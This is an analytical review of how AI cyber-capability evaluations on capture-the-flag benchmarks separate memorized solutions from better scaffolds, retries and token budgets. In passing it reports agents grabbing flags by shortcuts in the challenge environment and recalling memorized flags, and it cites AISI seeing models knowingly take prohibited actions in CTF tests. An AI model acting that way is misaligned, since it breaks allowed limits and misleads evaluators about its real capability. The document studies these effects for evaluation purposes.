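In principle, the public and private sets can differ in difficulty as long as the gap between their scores would have stayed constant without exposure. When scores are percentages, that gap rarely stays constant. Suppose there is no exposure, and an agent has a 20% chance per attempt of solving each public challenge and a 1% chance of solving each private one. Going from one attempt to 30 raises the public score by 80 points and the private score by 25. Difference-in-differences would then yield a false 55-point effect of exposure.

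Matching the average difficulty isn't enough. Suppose every public challenge has a 10% chance of being solved per attempt, while half of the private ones have a 20% chance and the rest are impossible. Both sets score 10% on average with one attempt. With 30 attempts, the public score is 96% and the private score is 50%, again without any exposure.

**Equal response to elicitation.** A new scaffold can raise scores more on one set of challenges than on another of equal difficulty. Developers often improve a scaffold by watching it fail on public challenges. Turtayev and colleagues, for instance, installed the packages that their model kept trying to use on InterCode-CTF. Such changes may help less on private challenges that need other tools, and the difference would then look like an effect of exposure. Different mixes of cryptography, web and reverse-engineering challenges in the two sets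 can cause the same error.

Changing the scale solves some of these problems. Adding percentage points can predict impossible scores. In an example from *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023), one group starts at 70% and the comparison group rises by 60 points, which implies a score of 130% for the first group. Predictions made in log-odds, the logarithm of P/(1 − P), always stay between 0% and 100%, and *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) recommends reporting results on that scale alongside ordinary probabilities. For the challenges with 20% and 1% chances, the scale ln(−ln(1 − P)) removes the false effect completely, because both sets move by ln 30.

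Changing the scale can't fix the problem for sets that start with the same average but respond differently, because their changes will be unequal on any scale. *Event-Study Designs for Discrete Outcomes with Latent Transition Heterogeneity* (2026) similarly finds that bias can remain after any such change of scale if two groups start with different distributions of outcomes. Testers therefore need to compare the success rates of individual challenges as well as the averages.

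The safest solution is to decide at random which challenges become public. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) shows that parallel trends hold on every scale essentially only if assignment is as good as random, if outcomes would have stayed constant without the treatment, or if the population is a mixture of these two cases. Stable outcomes are unlikely when models and scaffolds keep improving, but a test maker could write new challenges, publish the solutions to a random half, and keep the other half private until later models have been trained.

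## Ablations of scaffolds, tools and retries

An ablation changes one part of an agent's setup and keeps everything else the same. For the question of memorization, keeping the same model matters most. If its weights don't change, what it learned from writeups in training doesn't change either, so any difference in score beyond chance comes from the setup. The tasks and the agent's opportunities to look up solutions must also stay the same. Many comparisons of published scores, including the best-known series on InterCode-CTF, break at least one of these conditions.

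### InterCode-CTF from 40% to 95%

Turtayev and colleagues, who work at Palisade Research, an organization that studies dangerous AI capabilities, set their own result beside three earlier ones.

| Agent | Date | Solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original InterCode agent with GPT-4 | 2023 | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Google DeepMind's agent with Gemini 1.0 | March 2024 | 24 of 81 | 30% |
| EnIGMA, an agent with interactive tools | September 2024 | 72 of 100 | 72% |
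| Palisade's plain agent, mainly GPT-4o | December 2024 | 81 of 85 | 95% |

The model, scaffold, number of attempts and task set all change across the series. The two groups tested different models in different agents, so the drop from 40% to 30% does not mean that models got worse. Turtayev and colleagues suggest that GPT models may have started higher than Gemini models partly because the GPT training data included some of the test.

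The last jump, from EnIGMA to Palisade's agent, may be smaller than the 23 percentage points between their scores. EnIGMA solved 72 of the full 100 tasks, so it solved at most 72 of the 85 that Palisade kept. Palisade's lead on those 85 could be as small as nine tasks, or about 11 percentage points. The category scores are also hard to compare. Binary exploitation went from 0% of four tasks with the original agent to 100% of one task with Palisade's.

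### What Palisade's changes added

The agent that Palisade started from could take ten actions per task. It saw only its last five actions and their results, with each result cut to 500 characters. Palisade first gave it ten fresh attempts at each task instead of one, which raised the number of tasks solved, out of 85, from 40 to 53 with GPT-4 and from 26 to 43 with GPT-4o.

They then rebuilt the agent to address the failures they saw in its logs. They gave it its full history and longer results, installed more software, and used a structured output feature that makes the model reply in a valid format. They also tried several prompting strategies. The most successful was ReAct, in which the model writes down a thought before each action. Using GPT-4o for both the thoughts and the actions, this agent solved 83% of the tasks in ten turns.

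The final version allowed 30 turns and five attempts, and had a stronger model, o1-preview, write one plan partway through. The researchers credit this version with four more solved tasks, but a rise from 83% to 95% is about ten tasks, so they seem to be counting from a later ReAct agent that had more attempts. A more elaborate method, which explored several possible actions at each step and kept the most promising, did no better.

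Because the final agent uses two models, its 95% is not a pure elicitation result for either of them. But Turtayev and colleagues also tested a version in which GPT-4o wrote the plan as well. Their results therefore contain a series for GPT-4o alone, on the same 85 tasks:

| Setup, all with GPT-4o | Attempts | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, ten turns | 1 | 26 |
| Original agent, ten turns | 10 | 43 |
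| ReAct agent, ten turns | Not specified | About 71 |
| ReAct agent with planning, 30 turns | 5 | 79 |

With the same weights, GPT-4o solved three times as many of the same tasks. Extra attempts alone added 17 solved tasks, bringing the total to 43. The other changes then raised it to 79 with half as many attempts. This is much better evidence for elicitation than the rise from 40% to 95%, because GPT-4o had the same memory of picoCTF, the source of the tasks, in every configuration.

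To see which parts mattered, the researchers went back to the 81-task agent and changed one thing at a time.

| Change to the final agent | Solved | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No structured output | 73 | 8 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 | 4 |
| No planning step | 78 | 3 |
| No additional software packages | 78 | 3 |
| Commands stopped after 10 seconds instead of five minutes | 78 | 3 |
| Plan from GPT-4o instead of o1-preview | 79 | 2 |
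| GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o for thoughts and actions | 71 | 10 |

The last two rows change a model, so only the first five are ablations of the setup. Of these, structured output had the largest effect, perhaps because an agent that can't issue a valid command can't use its other advantages. The remaining losses are small enough that chance could explain some of them. Turtayev and colleagues give no error bars, and they noticed that an agent could solve a task in one attempt and fail it in the next with the same settings.

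The five setup losses add up to 21 tasks, well short of the 53-task rise for GPT-4o. None of the ablations in the table removes the ReAct prompting, the full history or the repeated attempts, which probably account for much of the rest. The components can also compensate for one another. An agent with five attempts, for instance, can fail one because of a bad plan and still solve the task. A small loss from removing a component therefore doesn't show that it would add little to a weak agent.

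Palisade also developed the agent on the same 85 tasks it used for the final score, so some of the gain may be specific to those tasks, even if the model memorized no solutions.

### Why quick solves are ambiguous

Turtayev and colleagues report that the ReAct agent often solved tasks in one or two turns, which they took as a sign of strong problem-solving. Like the quick solves in their contamination test, these could also mean that the task was easy or that the model remembered the flag or the method.

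A later audit, *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026), examined what agents did before the flag appeared. It covered 1,435 attempts by six recent models on 240 challenges, including some from InterCode-CTF and Cybench. Two language models labeled each step of every run, and people reviewed the flags that first appeared in a model's own reasoning. Agents typically used two or three different techniques in a run on InterCode-CTF, compared with nine on Cybench.

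The agents recovered 1,056 flags. About 73% came after an attack that could be confirmed from the log, and another 11% came from reasoning that human reviewers judged sound. The other 16% had neither kind of support. The most common shortcut in this group was coming across the flag in the challenge environment, which happened in 151 cases. Only 17 cases involved recall or an outside source.

Recall does happen, though. In one InterCode-CTF task, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to download and run a program, but the download failed every time. The agent then called the challenge "well-known" and gave the correct flag without the file.

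The reviewers classed nine flags as recalled. This is best read as the minimum number influenced by memory, because an agent that remembers a solution, writes the script and runs it leaves the same log as one that worked the solution out. Milner and colleagues would count both as genuine solves.

They also tried to find the unsupported flags without reconstructing the whole run. A keyword check on the command that produced the flag raised an alarm for 28% of the solves backed by an attack and 29% of the unsupported ones, so it could not tell them apart. Simple summaries of a run did little better.

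This audit helps interpret Palisade's own contamination test. Even if the agent remembered all nine flags it got right without solving the tasks, they would account for only a small part of GPT-4o's 53-task gain. Partial memories could still have contributed to the rest, and Turtayev and colleagues say neither their work nor EnIGMA gives conclusive evidence about contamination.

### Five ways to improve one agent

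In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Boyi Wei, Benedikt Stroebl and colleagues studied more systematically how much an attacker with little money could improve an agent without outside help.

The researchers started with one open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, in an existing scaffold from New York University. They removed faulty tasks from InterCode-CTF and split the remaining 90 into a development set of 54 and a test set of 36. To balance the two sets, they ran the original agent ten times on every task, sorted the tasks into five bands by success rate, and drew tasks for both sets from each band.

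The researchers then tried five kinds of improvement:

- **Repeated attempts:** the agent gets between one and ten fresh attempts.
- **More rounds:** the limit on actions within an attempt rises from 10 to 30.
- **Prompt refinement:** after each failure, the model reads the log and adds advice to its own prompt.
- **Self-training:** the researchers fine-tune the model on 33 of its own successful runs from the development set.
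- **Workflow refinement:** the model rewrites the control loop of its scaffold, using scores on the development set as feedback.

Self-training changes the weights, so it isn't strictly elicitation. It trains the model on its own runs, which adds no new writeups but could make those it has already memorized easier to recall.

Wei and colleagues list the average number of test tasks that each version left unsolved, which allows a direct comparison.

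| Method | Comparison | Unsolved, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | 1 to 10 attempts | 15.1 to 7.0 |
| More rounds | 10 to 30 rounds | 18.7 to 15.1 |
| Prompt refinement | 1 to 10 iterations | 16.2 to 6.7 |
| Self-training | 0 to 5 passes over the data | 16.2 to 16.8 |
| Workflow refinement | Original to second revision | 16.2 to 13.2 |

Repeated attempts and prompt refinement had by far the largest effects. Wei and colleagues consider prompt refinement more dangerous because it searches more efficiently. But by the tenth attempt the two methods differed by only 0.3 tasks, so most of the benefit seems to come from trying again.

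The evidence on self-training is less consistent. The researchers report that the model trained for five passes beat the original on the test set at every number of attempts, but by their count the number of unsolved tasks did not fall. Training for ten passes made the agent's attempts less varied, which reduced the benefit of retries.

They also compared the methods under a fixed budget of eight hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, which they priced at less than $36. That was enough for 33 attempts of 20 rounds each, five attempts of 50 rounds, or 15 iterations of prompt refinement. The starting agent solved 58% of the test tasks in a single attempt, and the best method raised this by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%. Because this gain compares one attempt with many, it does not mean that each attempt became 40% more likely to succeed.

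More rounds helped much less on harder tests. Going from 10 to 30 rounds raised the average number of solves from 2.0 to 2.5 on Cybench's 40 challenges and from 5.1 to 6.8 on NYU CTF Bench's 200. The extra rounds often only changed how the agent failed. On the NYU set, far fewer runs ended because the agent ran out of rounds, but more ended because it broke the required format or filled its memory.

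### What the split protects against

The 54/36 split guards against tuning an agent to the tasks later used to test it. Self-training and workflow refinement used only the development set, so any improvement on the test set had to carry over from different tasks. Palisade's design did not have this protection.

The other three methods don't benefit from the split in this way, because they operate directly on the test tasks. Prompt refinement uses the agent's failed runs on a task to write advice for the same task. This reasonably models an attacker who can keep trying against one target, but the advice may be useless on other tasks.

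The split also does not protect against memorization during Qwen's original training. Both sets come from the same public competition, and writeups for either could have been in the training data. Balancing the sets by difficulty may even distribute memorized tasks between them in proportion, because the model will tend to have a high success rate on those tasks and they will be classed as easy.

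### Temperature and other sampling settings

Some elicitation choices leave the scaffold alone and change only how the model picks its words. Shao, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, tested three of them on 50 challenges from NYU CTF Bench. They kept D-CIPHER, a scaffold in which a planning agent hands tasks to other agents, and varied:

- temperature, from 0 to 1
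- top-p, which restricts the model to its most likely next tokens, from 0.25 to 1
- the maximum length of a reply, from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens

Claude 4 Sonnet solved the most challenges, 38, with temperature and top-p set to 1 and a maximum reply length of 4,096 tokens. With top-p between 0.25 and 0.85, it solved 32 to 34. Changing temperature or top-p barely affected GPT-4.1, whose best score was 21, but doubling its maximum reply length to 8,192 tokens cut its solves from 20 to 10.

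Claude scored highest at the default value of each of the three settings, so all three peaks come from the same configuration and apparently the same run of 50 single attempts. They are weaker evidence than three separate peaks would be, because a lucky run would inflate all three effects. The halving of GPT-4.1's score is harder to attribute to chance, although Shao and colleagues don't establish why longer replies lowered it so much.

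The temperature results are also weak evidence that Claude did not rely mainly on reciting long memorized solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a higher temperature sharply reduced small models' scores on mathematics problems they had memorized. Claude's score might have dropped at a temperature of 1 if it had relied mainly on such recitation, but it rose. Claude could still have recalled a short flag or a useful hint.

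### Several scaffolds on one model

Researchers have since compared whole scaffolds while keeping the model fixed. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran Alias Robotics' alias2-mini in five scaffolds on 33 Cybench challenges, with the same time limit for each challenge. The scaffolds solved 15, 15, 10, 10 and 7 challenges, so changing only the scaffold could double the score.

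Some of that difference comes from budget. The weakest scaffold stopped at $10 or 100 turns per run and read 159 million tokens in total, compared with about a billion for one of the two leaders. But the other leader needed only 339 million to reach the same 15 solves, so more tokens did not guarantee a better score. The exact ranking is also uncertain, because two challenges changed between solved and unsolved when the researchers reran four of the scaffolds in parallel, and because some numbers in their text conflict with their tables.

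Simpler scaffolds sometimes score higher than elaborate ones. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 specialized hacking agents and two general coding agents, all using DeepSeek v3.2, on web challenges from the security company XBOW, chosen to limit contamination. The coding agents scored 72 and 69 with minimal prompts, ahead of most of the specialized ones. Removing the external knowledge bases from six agents significantly improved three of them. One agent's score rose from 42 to 57 because it had been pursuing the wrong weaknesses based on the retrieved material.

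Two other studies used XBOW challenges and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) kept GPT-5.2 fixed and added components one at a time on 104 challenges. The score rose from 54% to 68% with better tool interfaces, to 77% with a planner and to 85% with a separate memory. The gains depend on the order in which the components were added, since the study added memory only after the agent had the other two.

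*Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 30 challenges in three scaffolds of increasing complexity, with three runs per challenge in each scaffold. Every scaffold solved 19 challenges at least once. The number of successful runs, out of 90 per scaffold, rose from 45 with the simplest scaffold to 50 when a second agent checked each action, and to 53 when a planner was also added. Replacing GPT-5 with the older GPT-4.1 in the simplest scaffold had a much larger effect, reducing the number of solved challenges from 19 to 9.

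The choice of score explains part of the apparent conflict. In the study by Bouchari and colleagues, more complex scaffolds raised the average single-attempt score from 50% to 59% but did not increase the share of challenges solved at least once in three runs. The better scaffolds made the agent more reliable on challenges it could already solve sometimes, so the gain disappeared when the agent had three attempts. The two studies also used different selections of challenges and different starting agents, and a crude starting agent leaves more room for improvement.

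### A fixed memory can still contribute

An ablation on public tasks can show that the better setup caused the gain, but not that the same change would have helped as much with a model that had not already seen the solutions.

Extra attempts can help a model use a solution it partly remembers, and other successful changes may do the same. More turns let a model correct details it remembered wrongly. Even structured output helps an agent submit a flag whether it recalled the flag or worked it out. Elicitation did produce Palisade's 53-task gain, but nobody knows how large the gain would have been on unfamiliar tasks of the same difficulty.

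*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* acknowledges that public walkthroughs may have inflated its scores on one of its other tests. It argues that the agent's planner and memory should still carry over to new targets, because they address planning and don't supply knowledge of particular vulnerabilities. The agent's knowledge base also excluded CTF writeups, which removed one source of solutions during the test but not what GPT-5.2 learned in training. A planner that helps the agent abandon dead ends may be most useful when the model partly remembers the solution.

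Better scaffolds raised scores on the XBOW tasks even though XBOW doesn't publish official solutions, so elicitation gains are not confined to tests with official answers online. But other people may have posted solutions, and the models and tasks differ too much from Palisade's to compare the size of the gains.

A prompt can also change how much a model relies on memory. In one experiment, *CTFusion* (2026) told the agent not to use prior knowledge of the challenge and kept the model, tools and cost limit the same. The agent's score on NYU CTF Bench fell by about a third.

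## Token-budget sweeps on public and private tasks

One of the simplest changes to an agent's setup is to let it work for longer, since the model, tools and prompts can stay the same. Testers can do this as easily on private challenges as on public ones. The ablations on InterCode-CTF and NYU CTF Bench used public tasks, where a better setup may have raised scores partly by helping the model use solutions it remembered. That is much less likely on private tasks.

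### Many budgets from one set of runs

A tester can measure success rates at many token budgets in one experiment by running the agent with a large budget and recording how many tokens it had used when it first found the flag. A run that succeeds after 3 million tokens counts as a success only at budgets of 3 million or more. Averaging over all the runs gives a cumulative success curve, which plots the success rate against the budget.

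McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, define the curve as follows:

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

S(t) = (1/N) × the sum of Sᵢ(t) over all N runs

For a CTF challenge, sᵢ is 1 if run i ever finds the flag and 0 if it doesn't, κᵢ is the token count at the first success, and t is the token budget. Suppose a tester makes five runs with a limit of 50 million tokens. Three succeed, after 0.5, 4 and 30 million tokens, and two fail. The success rate is 20% at a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% at 10 million and 60% at 50 million.

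Every point on the curve comes from the same runs, so a lucky batch of runs at the larger budget can't create a false gain. But the curve can never fall, because a success stays counted at every larger budget, so only the size of the rise is informative. The method also assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way with a smaller budget, which may be wrong if the agent is told its limit and paces itself.

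On private tasks, the low-budget end of the curve also gives the score for weak elicitation without exposure, without extra runs. This score is often missing from the four-way comparison of exposure and elicitation.

To judge whether a curve has flattened, McFadyen and colleagues measure its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

g = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and a curve counts as flat if its result is below 1. Since log₁₀(2) is about 0.30, this means the last doubling of tokens added less than about 0.3 points.

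### Private tasks with 50 million tokens

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular each ran a sweep on some of their own private tasks. They published the results in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026). AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

Runs of this length overflow a model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. AISI therefore used compaction, which condenses the earlier history so that the agent can keep working. Irregular did something similar.

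On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Models released in November 2025 gained more from large budgets than older models did. AISI writes that extra budget had rarely changed results before then, because many models got stuck early.

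Each doubling of the token budget gives roughly the same improvement, so later gains take many more tokens. Going from 1 to 2 million tokens takes an extra million, while going from 25 to 50 million takes an extra 25 million. Even so, AISI's runs cost only around $10 on average and never more than $60, which many attackers could easily afford.

The steady rise probably reflects the mix of tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that tasks that take people longer also require more tokens, so each larger budget makes another group of tasks solvable. The latest models scored even higher with more than 100 million tokens.

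The 8% figure is a share of tasks, not an eight-point rise in the average success rate. AISI says it had enough runs to show the effect but too few to estimate success rates precisely.

McFadyen and colleagues at AISI analyzed ten models on 71 of the Institute's CTF tasks, with five runs per task and the same limit of 50 million tokens. The models ranged from o3, released in April 2025, to Claude Mythos Preview, released a year later. None of the ten curves had flattened at the limit.

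A curve counts as still rising if just two of a model's 355 runs (five on each of 71 tasks) succeed between 25 and 50 million tokens. The finding therefore shows that budget still mattered at the limit for every model, but it doesn't establish that larger budgets would bring large gains.

The slopes are more informative. McFadyen and colleagues measured how quickly each curve rose after the model began to solve tasks, and newer models almost always had steeper curves. The rank correlation between release date and slope was 0.94, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

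McFadyen and colleagues reused CTF results that AISI had already collected, so their result isn't an independent replication of the earlier study. Irregular's sweep is better support for the general finding because it used different tasks and a different kind of limit.

The gains from larger budgets will also shrink as models approach a perfect score. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), a newer version of Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in the suite on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens, so a larger budget could not raise its score on them.

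The token budget affects apparent progress as well as individual scores. For models released over the past year, AISI estimates that the trend in the length of tasks they can complete is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Readers usually can't correct published scores for this because 42 of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed for the benchmarks they studied gave no token limit.

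### Whether memory could explain the private gains

A model is unlikely to have memorized the solution to an unpublished task, so these sweeps are the cleanest evidence so far that a larger token budget can raise CTF scores without recalled solutions. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how private the tasks are.

AISI's test suite was once partly public. In 2024, the US standards agency NIST reported that 15 of its 47 challenges were public and the other 32 were privately developed. The suite has since grown to 95 tasks, and AISI built the advanced ones with the security firms Irregular and Crystal Peak Security, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

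If all 15 public challenges were among the 71 that McFadyen and colleagues analyzed, they would make up about a fifth of the set and probably wouldn't explain many of the late solves. AISI used 50 million tokens for the two harder tiers and 2.5 million for the easier ones in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), which suggests that large budgets matter mainly on the advanced tasks. Private tasks can also leak through testing, since running a commercial model usually means sending the challenge to the developer's servers. There is no sign that this happened here.

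The techniques needed for private tasks are much more widely known than the tasks themselves. The Decoder lists reverse engineering, memory flaws and attacks on cryptography among the topics of AISI's advanced tasks, and public writeups cover all of these at length. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* calls the company's own private tasks "pristine", but a new challenge can still require a well-known attack. A larger token budget gives the agent time to try more familiar attacks until one works. Solving a challenge this way mostly counts as skill, unless the challenge is so close to a published one that the model can reuse most of a remembered solution.

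Feedback is another possible source of the gains. AISI's agents found out whether they had completed the task but got no hints about partial progress. An agent that knows its answer is wrong can keep searching, but without that feedback it might stop with many tokens left.

McFadyen and colleagues tested five other benchmarks with and without feedback, but tested the CTF tasks only with it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that the models answered without tools, raising the token budget from its usual level added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. On FrontierMath, where the models could run code to check their work, the gains were almost equal, at 11.9 points with feedback and 11.4 without.

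CTF challenges seem closer to FrontierMath, because an agent can test an exploit and often recognize a flag by its format. Feedback therefore probably accounts for only a modest part of the gain, though this experiment included only 12 FrontierMath problems. Even a large gain from feedback would not be evidence of memorization, because feedback is part of elicitation.

AISI's main caveat is that it cannot precisely separate the contribution of the scaffold's design from that of the model. This doesn't undermine the basic finding, since the scaffold stays the same along each model's curve. But it does limit what "budget alone" means, because without compaction an agent might have had no good way to use its last 40 million tokens, and the curve could have flattened much earlier.

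The caveat matters more for the claim that newer models make better use of large budgets. AISI compared models in the same type of scaffold, which supports the claim, but that type may suit newer models better than older ones.

Longer runs also give an agent more time to find a shortcut, and The Decoder reports that AISI has seen models knowingly take prohibited actions in CTF tests.

### Budget curves on Cybench

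Earlier sweeps on public challenges looked very different. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a joint exercise by AISI and similar bodies in other countries. They tested two unnamed models on Cybench and InterCode-CTF and calculated scores for budgets from 10,000 to 5 million tokens. Both models reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens.

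Doubling the token limit for one of the models from 2.5 to 5 million made almost no difference on Cybench, even though the model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts. Seah and colleagues concluded that it was using its tokens unproductively. Both models solved only about a tenth of the Cybench challenges, so extra tokens did little to help them capture flags using whatever they remembered of the public solutions.

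Newer models have more to gain from larger budgets. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (July 2026) published budget curves for several recent models on 39 Cybench challenges, with three runs per challenge. They capped spending, usually at $2.10 per run, without telling the agents. After the runs finished, they counted only the successes that had cost $0.80 or less.

| Model | Solved within $0.80 | Solved within $2.10 | Gain in points (95% interval) |
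|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 (0.0 to 6.0) |

A fourth model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, showed no gain, but only because its runs had a limit of $0.75 to begin with.

Letting DeepSeek v4 Flash spend more than $0.80 raised the total cost by about 60% but the number of successful runs by only about 13%. The agent kept finding flags even after 800 tool calls. If it had remembered complete solutions to those challenges, it would probably have used them much sooner, although a vague memory could still have helped.

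GPT-5.5's nearly flat curve is mostly a ceiling effect. The model succeeded in 110 of its 117 runs, and Kassianik and colleagues classified the other seven as refusals, which they counted as failures. GPT-5.5 therefore seems to have solved every challenge it did not refuse, so a larger budget had nothing to improve.

Kassianik and colleagues checked for memorized solutions on their other benchmark, a public set of questions about defending a network, but not on Cybench. Without any tools or data, GPT-5.5 earned 55% of the points, while the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna earned 13%. Models can therefore differ greatly in how much of a public test they can answer from memory and guesswork, but these scores can't be used to estimate that share for Cybench, where the flags are much harder to guess.

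### What the slope of a public curve could reveal

Memorization could make the curve for public tasks flatter than the curve for private tasks. If a model has memorized complete solutions, it will solve many public challenges with very few tokens, so the curve will start high and have little room to rise. But memorization could also make the curve steeper, because a larger budget, like extra attempts, gives a model more chances to use a solution it has only partly memorized.

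Exposure could even leave the slope unchanged. Suppose, as a simplified version of AISI's pattern, that a score rises by five points with every doubling of the token budget, and that exposure lets the agent solve each challenge with a fifth of the tokens. The exposed agent would then score about 12 points higher at every budget, because needing a fifth of the tokens is equivalent to about 2.3 doublings of the budget. Both curves would have the same slope until one of them approached the ceiling, so a tester who compared only the slopes would miss the effect.

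The height of the curves therefore matters as much as the slope, but height also depends on how hard the challenges are. An easy private set could produce the same curve as a hard public set whose solutions the model has memorized.

The published studies can't resolve this because they differ too much to compare. AISI tested ten models on its private tasks, and none of them has a Cybench curve in the study by Kassianik and colleagues. That study limited each run by dollars and AISI limited it by tokens, and a dollar buys a different number of tokens from each developer. The Cybench runs also stopped at $2.10, while AISI's runs cost about $10 on average.

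A direct comparison would run the same models, with the same scaffold, feedback and token limit, on public and private challenges with a similar spread of difficulty. A difference-in-differences analysis could then estimate how much exposure inflates the gain from a larger budget.

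## Experiments that supply or withhold published solutions

Some experiments keep an agent's setup fixed and vary its access to published solutions, unlike ablations and budget sweeps, which vary the setup instead. Researchers give a model writeups, train it on them, let it search for them, or tell it to ignore what it remembers, and then compare the scores. These comparisons get closer to the effect of exposure than a series of published scores can, but few of them test the case that worries evaluators most, in which a model learns the solutions to its own test during ordinary training.

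### Writeups in the prompt

In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) put published solutions directly in models' prompts. For CTF-Dojo, their collection of 658 challenges for training agents, they gathered 8,361 public writeups and matched 252 of them to 150 of the challenges (23%). They removed the flags, checked the matched writeups by hand, and told the models to use them only as inspiration.

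| Model | Solved without writeups | Solved with writeups | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 46.4% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.0% | 39.7% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 30.4% | 33.9% | 12% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 23.9% | 32.5% | 36% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.2% | 24.3% | 41% |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.9% | 21.1% | 64% |

The 64% relative gain that Zhuo and colleagues highlight is for the weakest model, and it is large mainly because that model's starting score was so low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained more in percentage points.

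These figures understate how much a writeup helped, because they cover all 658 challenges and only 150 of those had a writeup. The models solved 49 more challenges on average with writeups than without. If all the extra solves came from those 150 challenges, a writeup raised the chance of success by about 33 percentage points.

Following a writeup in the prompt is closer to lookup than to memorization. Because a remembered writeup is usually less complete than one in the prompt, the result probably gives a rough upper limit on how much a model could gain from remembering the method but not the flag. That limit could be too low if the models had already memorized some of the writeups, since reading them again would then add little.

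### Training on writeups for other challenges

The same group used writeups as training material in *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They started with 6,188 writeups covering 4,610 challenges and used two copies of a language model to simulate each solution. One copy acted as a contestant and was given only the challenge. The other was given the writeup and the flag, and it simulated the computer by generating plausible output for each command, sometimes with a small hint. The researchers then trained open models on 9,464 of these simulated runs.

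Zhuo and colleagues' best model averaged 33.4% across InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench. They report the gain from training as 13.1 points in one place and 11.4 in another, apparently because they use two different scores for the same model before training, 20.3% and 22.0%.

They excluded writeups from every competition that the three test sets draw on, so the simulated runs should not contain solutions to the test challenges. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from learning that carries over between challenges. A model could recite a memorized answer only if it had seen a nearly identical challenge.

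The models learned more than security skills. One seven-billion-parameter model built for software engineering scored zero on all three tests before training because it failed to follow basic instructions, but it solved 46% of InterCode-CTF after training. The simulated runs use the format of EnIGMA, the agent that solved 72 InterCode-CTF tasks in 2024, and the researchers tested their models in an improved version of the same scaffold. Some of the gain probably came from practice at operating that scaffold, which is more like better elicitation than exposure to published solutions.

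CTF-Dojo offers some support for this reading. Training on only 486 successful runs, from real attempts at 274 challenges, raised the same 32-billion-parameter model's score to 31.9%. This nearly matched Cyber-Zero's score with about a twentieth as many runs. If the models had mainly been memorizing solutions, Cyber-Zero's far larger set should have helped much more, though models may also learn more from each real run than from each simulated one.

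The overlap check for CTF-Dojo was probably looser. Zhuo and colleagues removed three challenges by hand because they also appeared in the test sets, but a manual check can miss matches. They also removed the writeups from the training runs and checked a fifth of the runs for leftover hints. Milner and colleagues object that CTF-Dojo accepts any run that produced the right flag, without examining how the agent got it. A run that found the flag by a shortcut could therefore become a training example.

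One CTF-Dojo result suggests that recalled flags were not a major source of its solves. The researchers varied the environment between attempts by moving files, changing network ports, adding irrelevant code and, where the challenge allowed it, generating a new flag. With four attempts, Qwen3-Coder solved 211 challenges in the varied environments and 169 in fixed ones, while DeepSeek-V3 solved 217 and 156. Models that relied on recalled flags should have done worse whenever the flag changed. But the variation also helped agents get around faulty setups, and those extra solves could have hidden a small loss of solves that depended on recalled flags.

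Neither project could control what Qwen3 had learned before the researchers began. The model may already have seen solutions to the test challenges, and practice working as an agent could have made those memorized solutions easier to use.

### Controlled exposure outside cybersecurity

Singh's LeakScale experiment measures the effect of exposure more cleanly than any of the CTF studies, though none of its tasks involves cybersecurity. Two copies of a model each learned the answers to half of the tasks. Each task is a short database query or Python function with one value missing, and the model picks the value from four options. A private list determines which option is right, so skill does not help. The copies scored about 25%, the level of chance, on tasks whose answers they had not seen and between 28% and 36% on those whose answers they had.

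This is a clean test of recall, but the size of the effect doesn't transfer to CTF scores. An agent that has never seen a CTF solution can still work it out, and one that has seen it may remember a method instead of a single value. The gain of 3 to 11 points also depends partly on artificial settings. Each copy saw each of its answers 64 times, and Singh seems to have then applied the trained changes at well below full strength.

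Exposure still added 3 to 10 points after Singh reworded the tasks, and 3 to 6 points after Singh renamed the fields and regenerated the data. CTF test makers who change only the surface details of a challenge may therefore leave some of the advantage in place.

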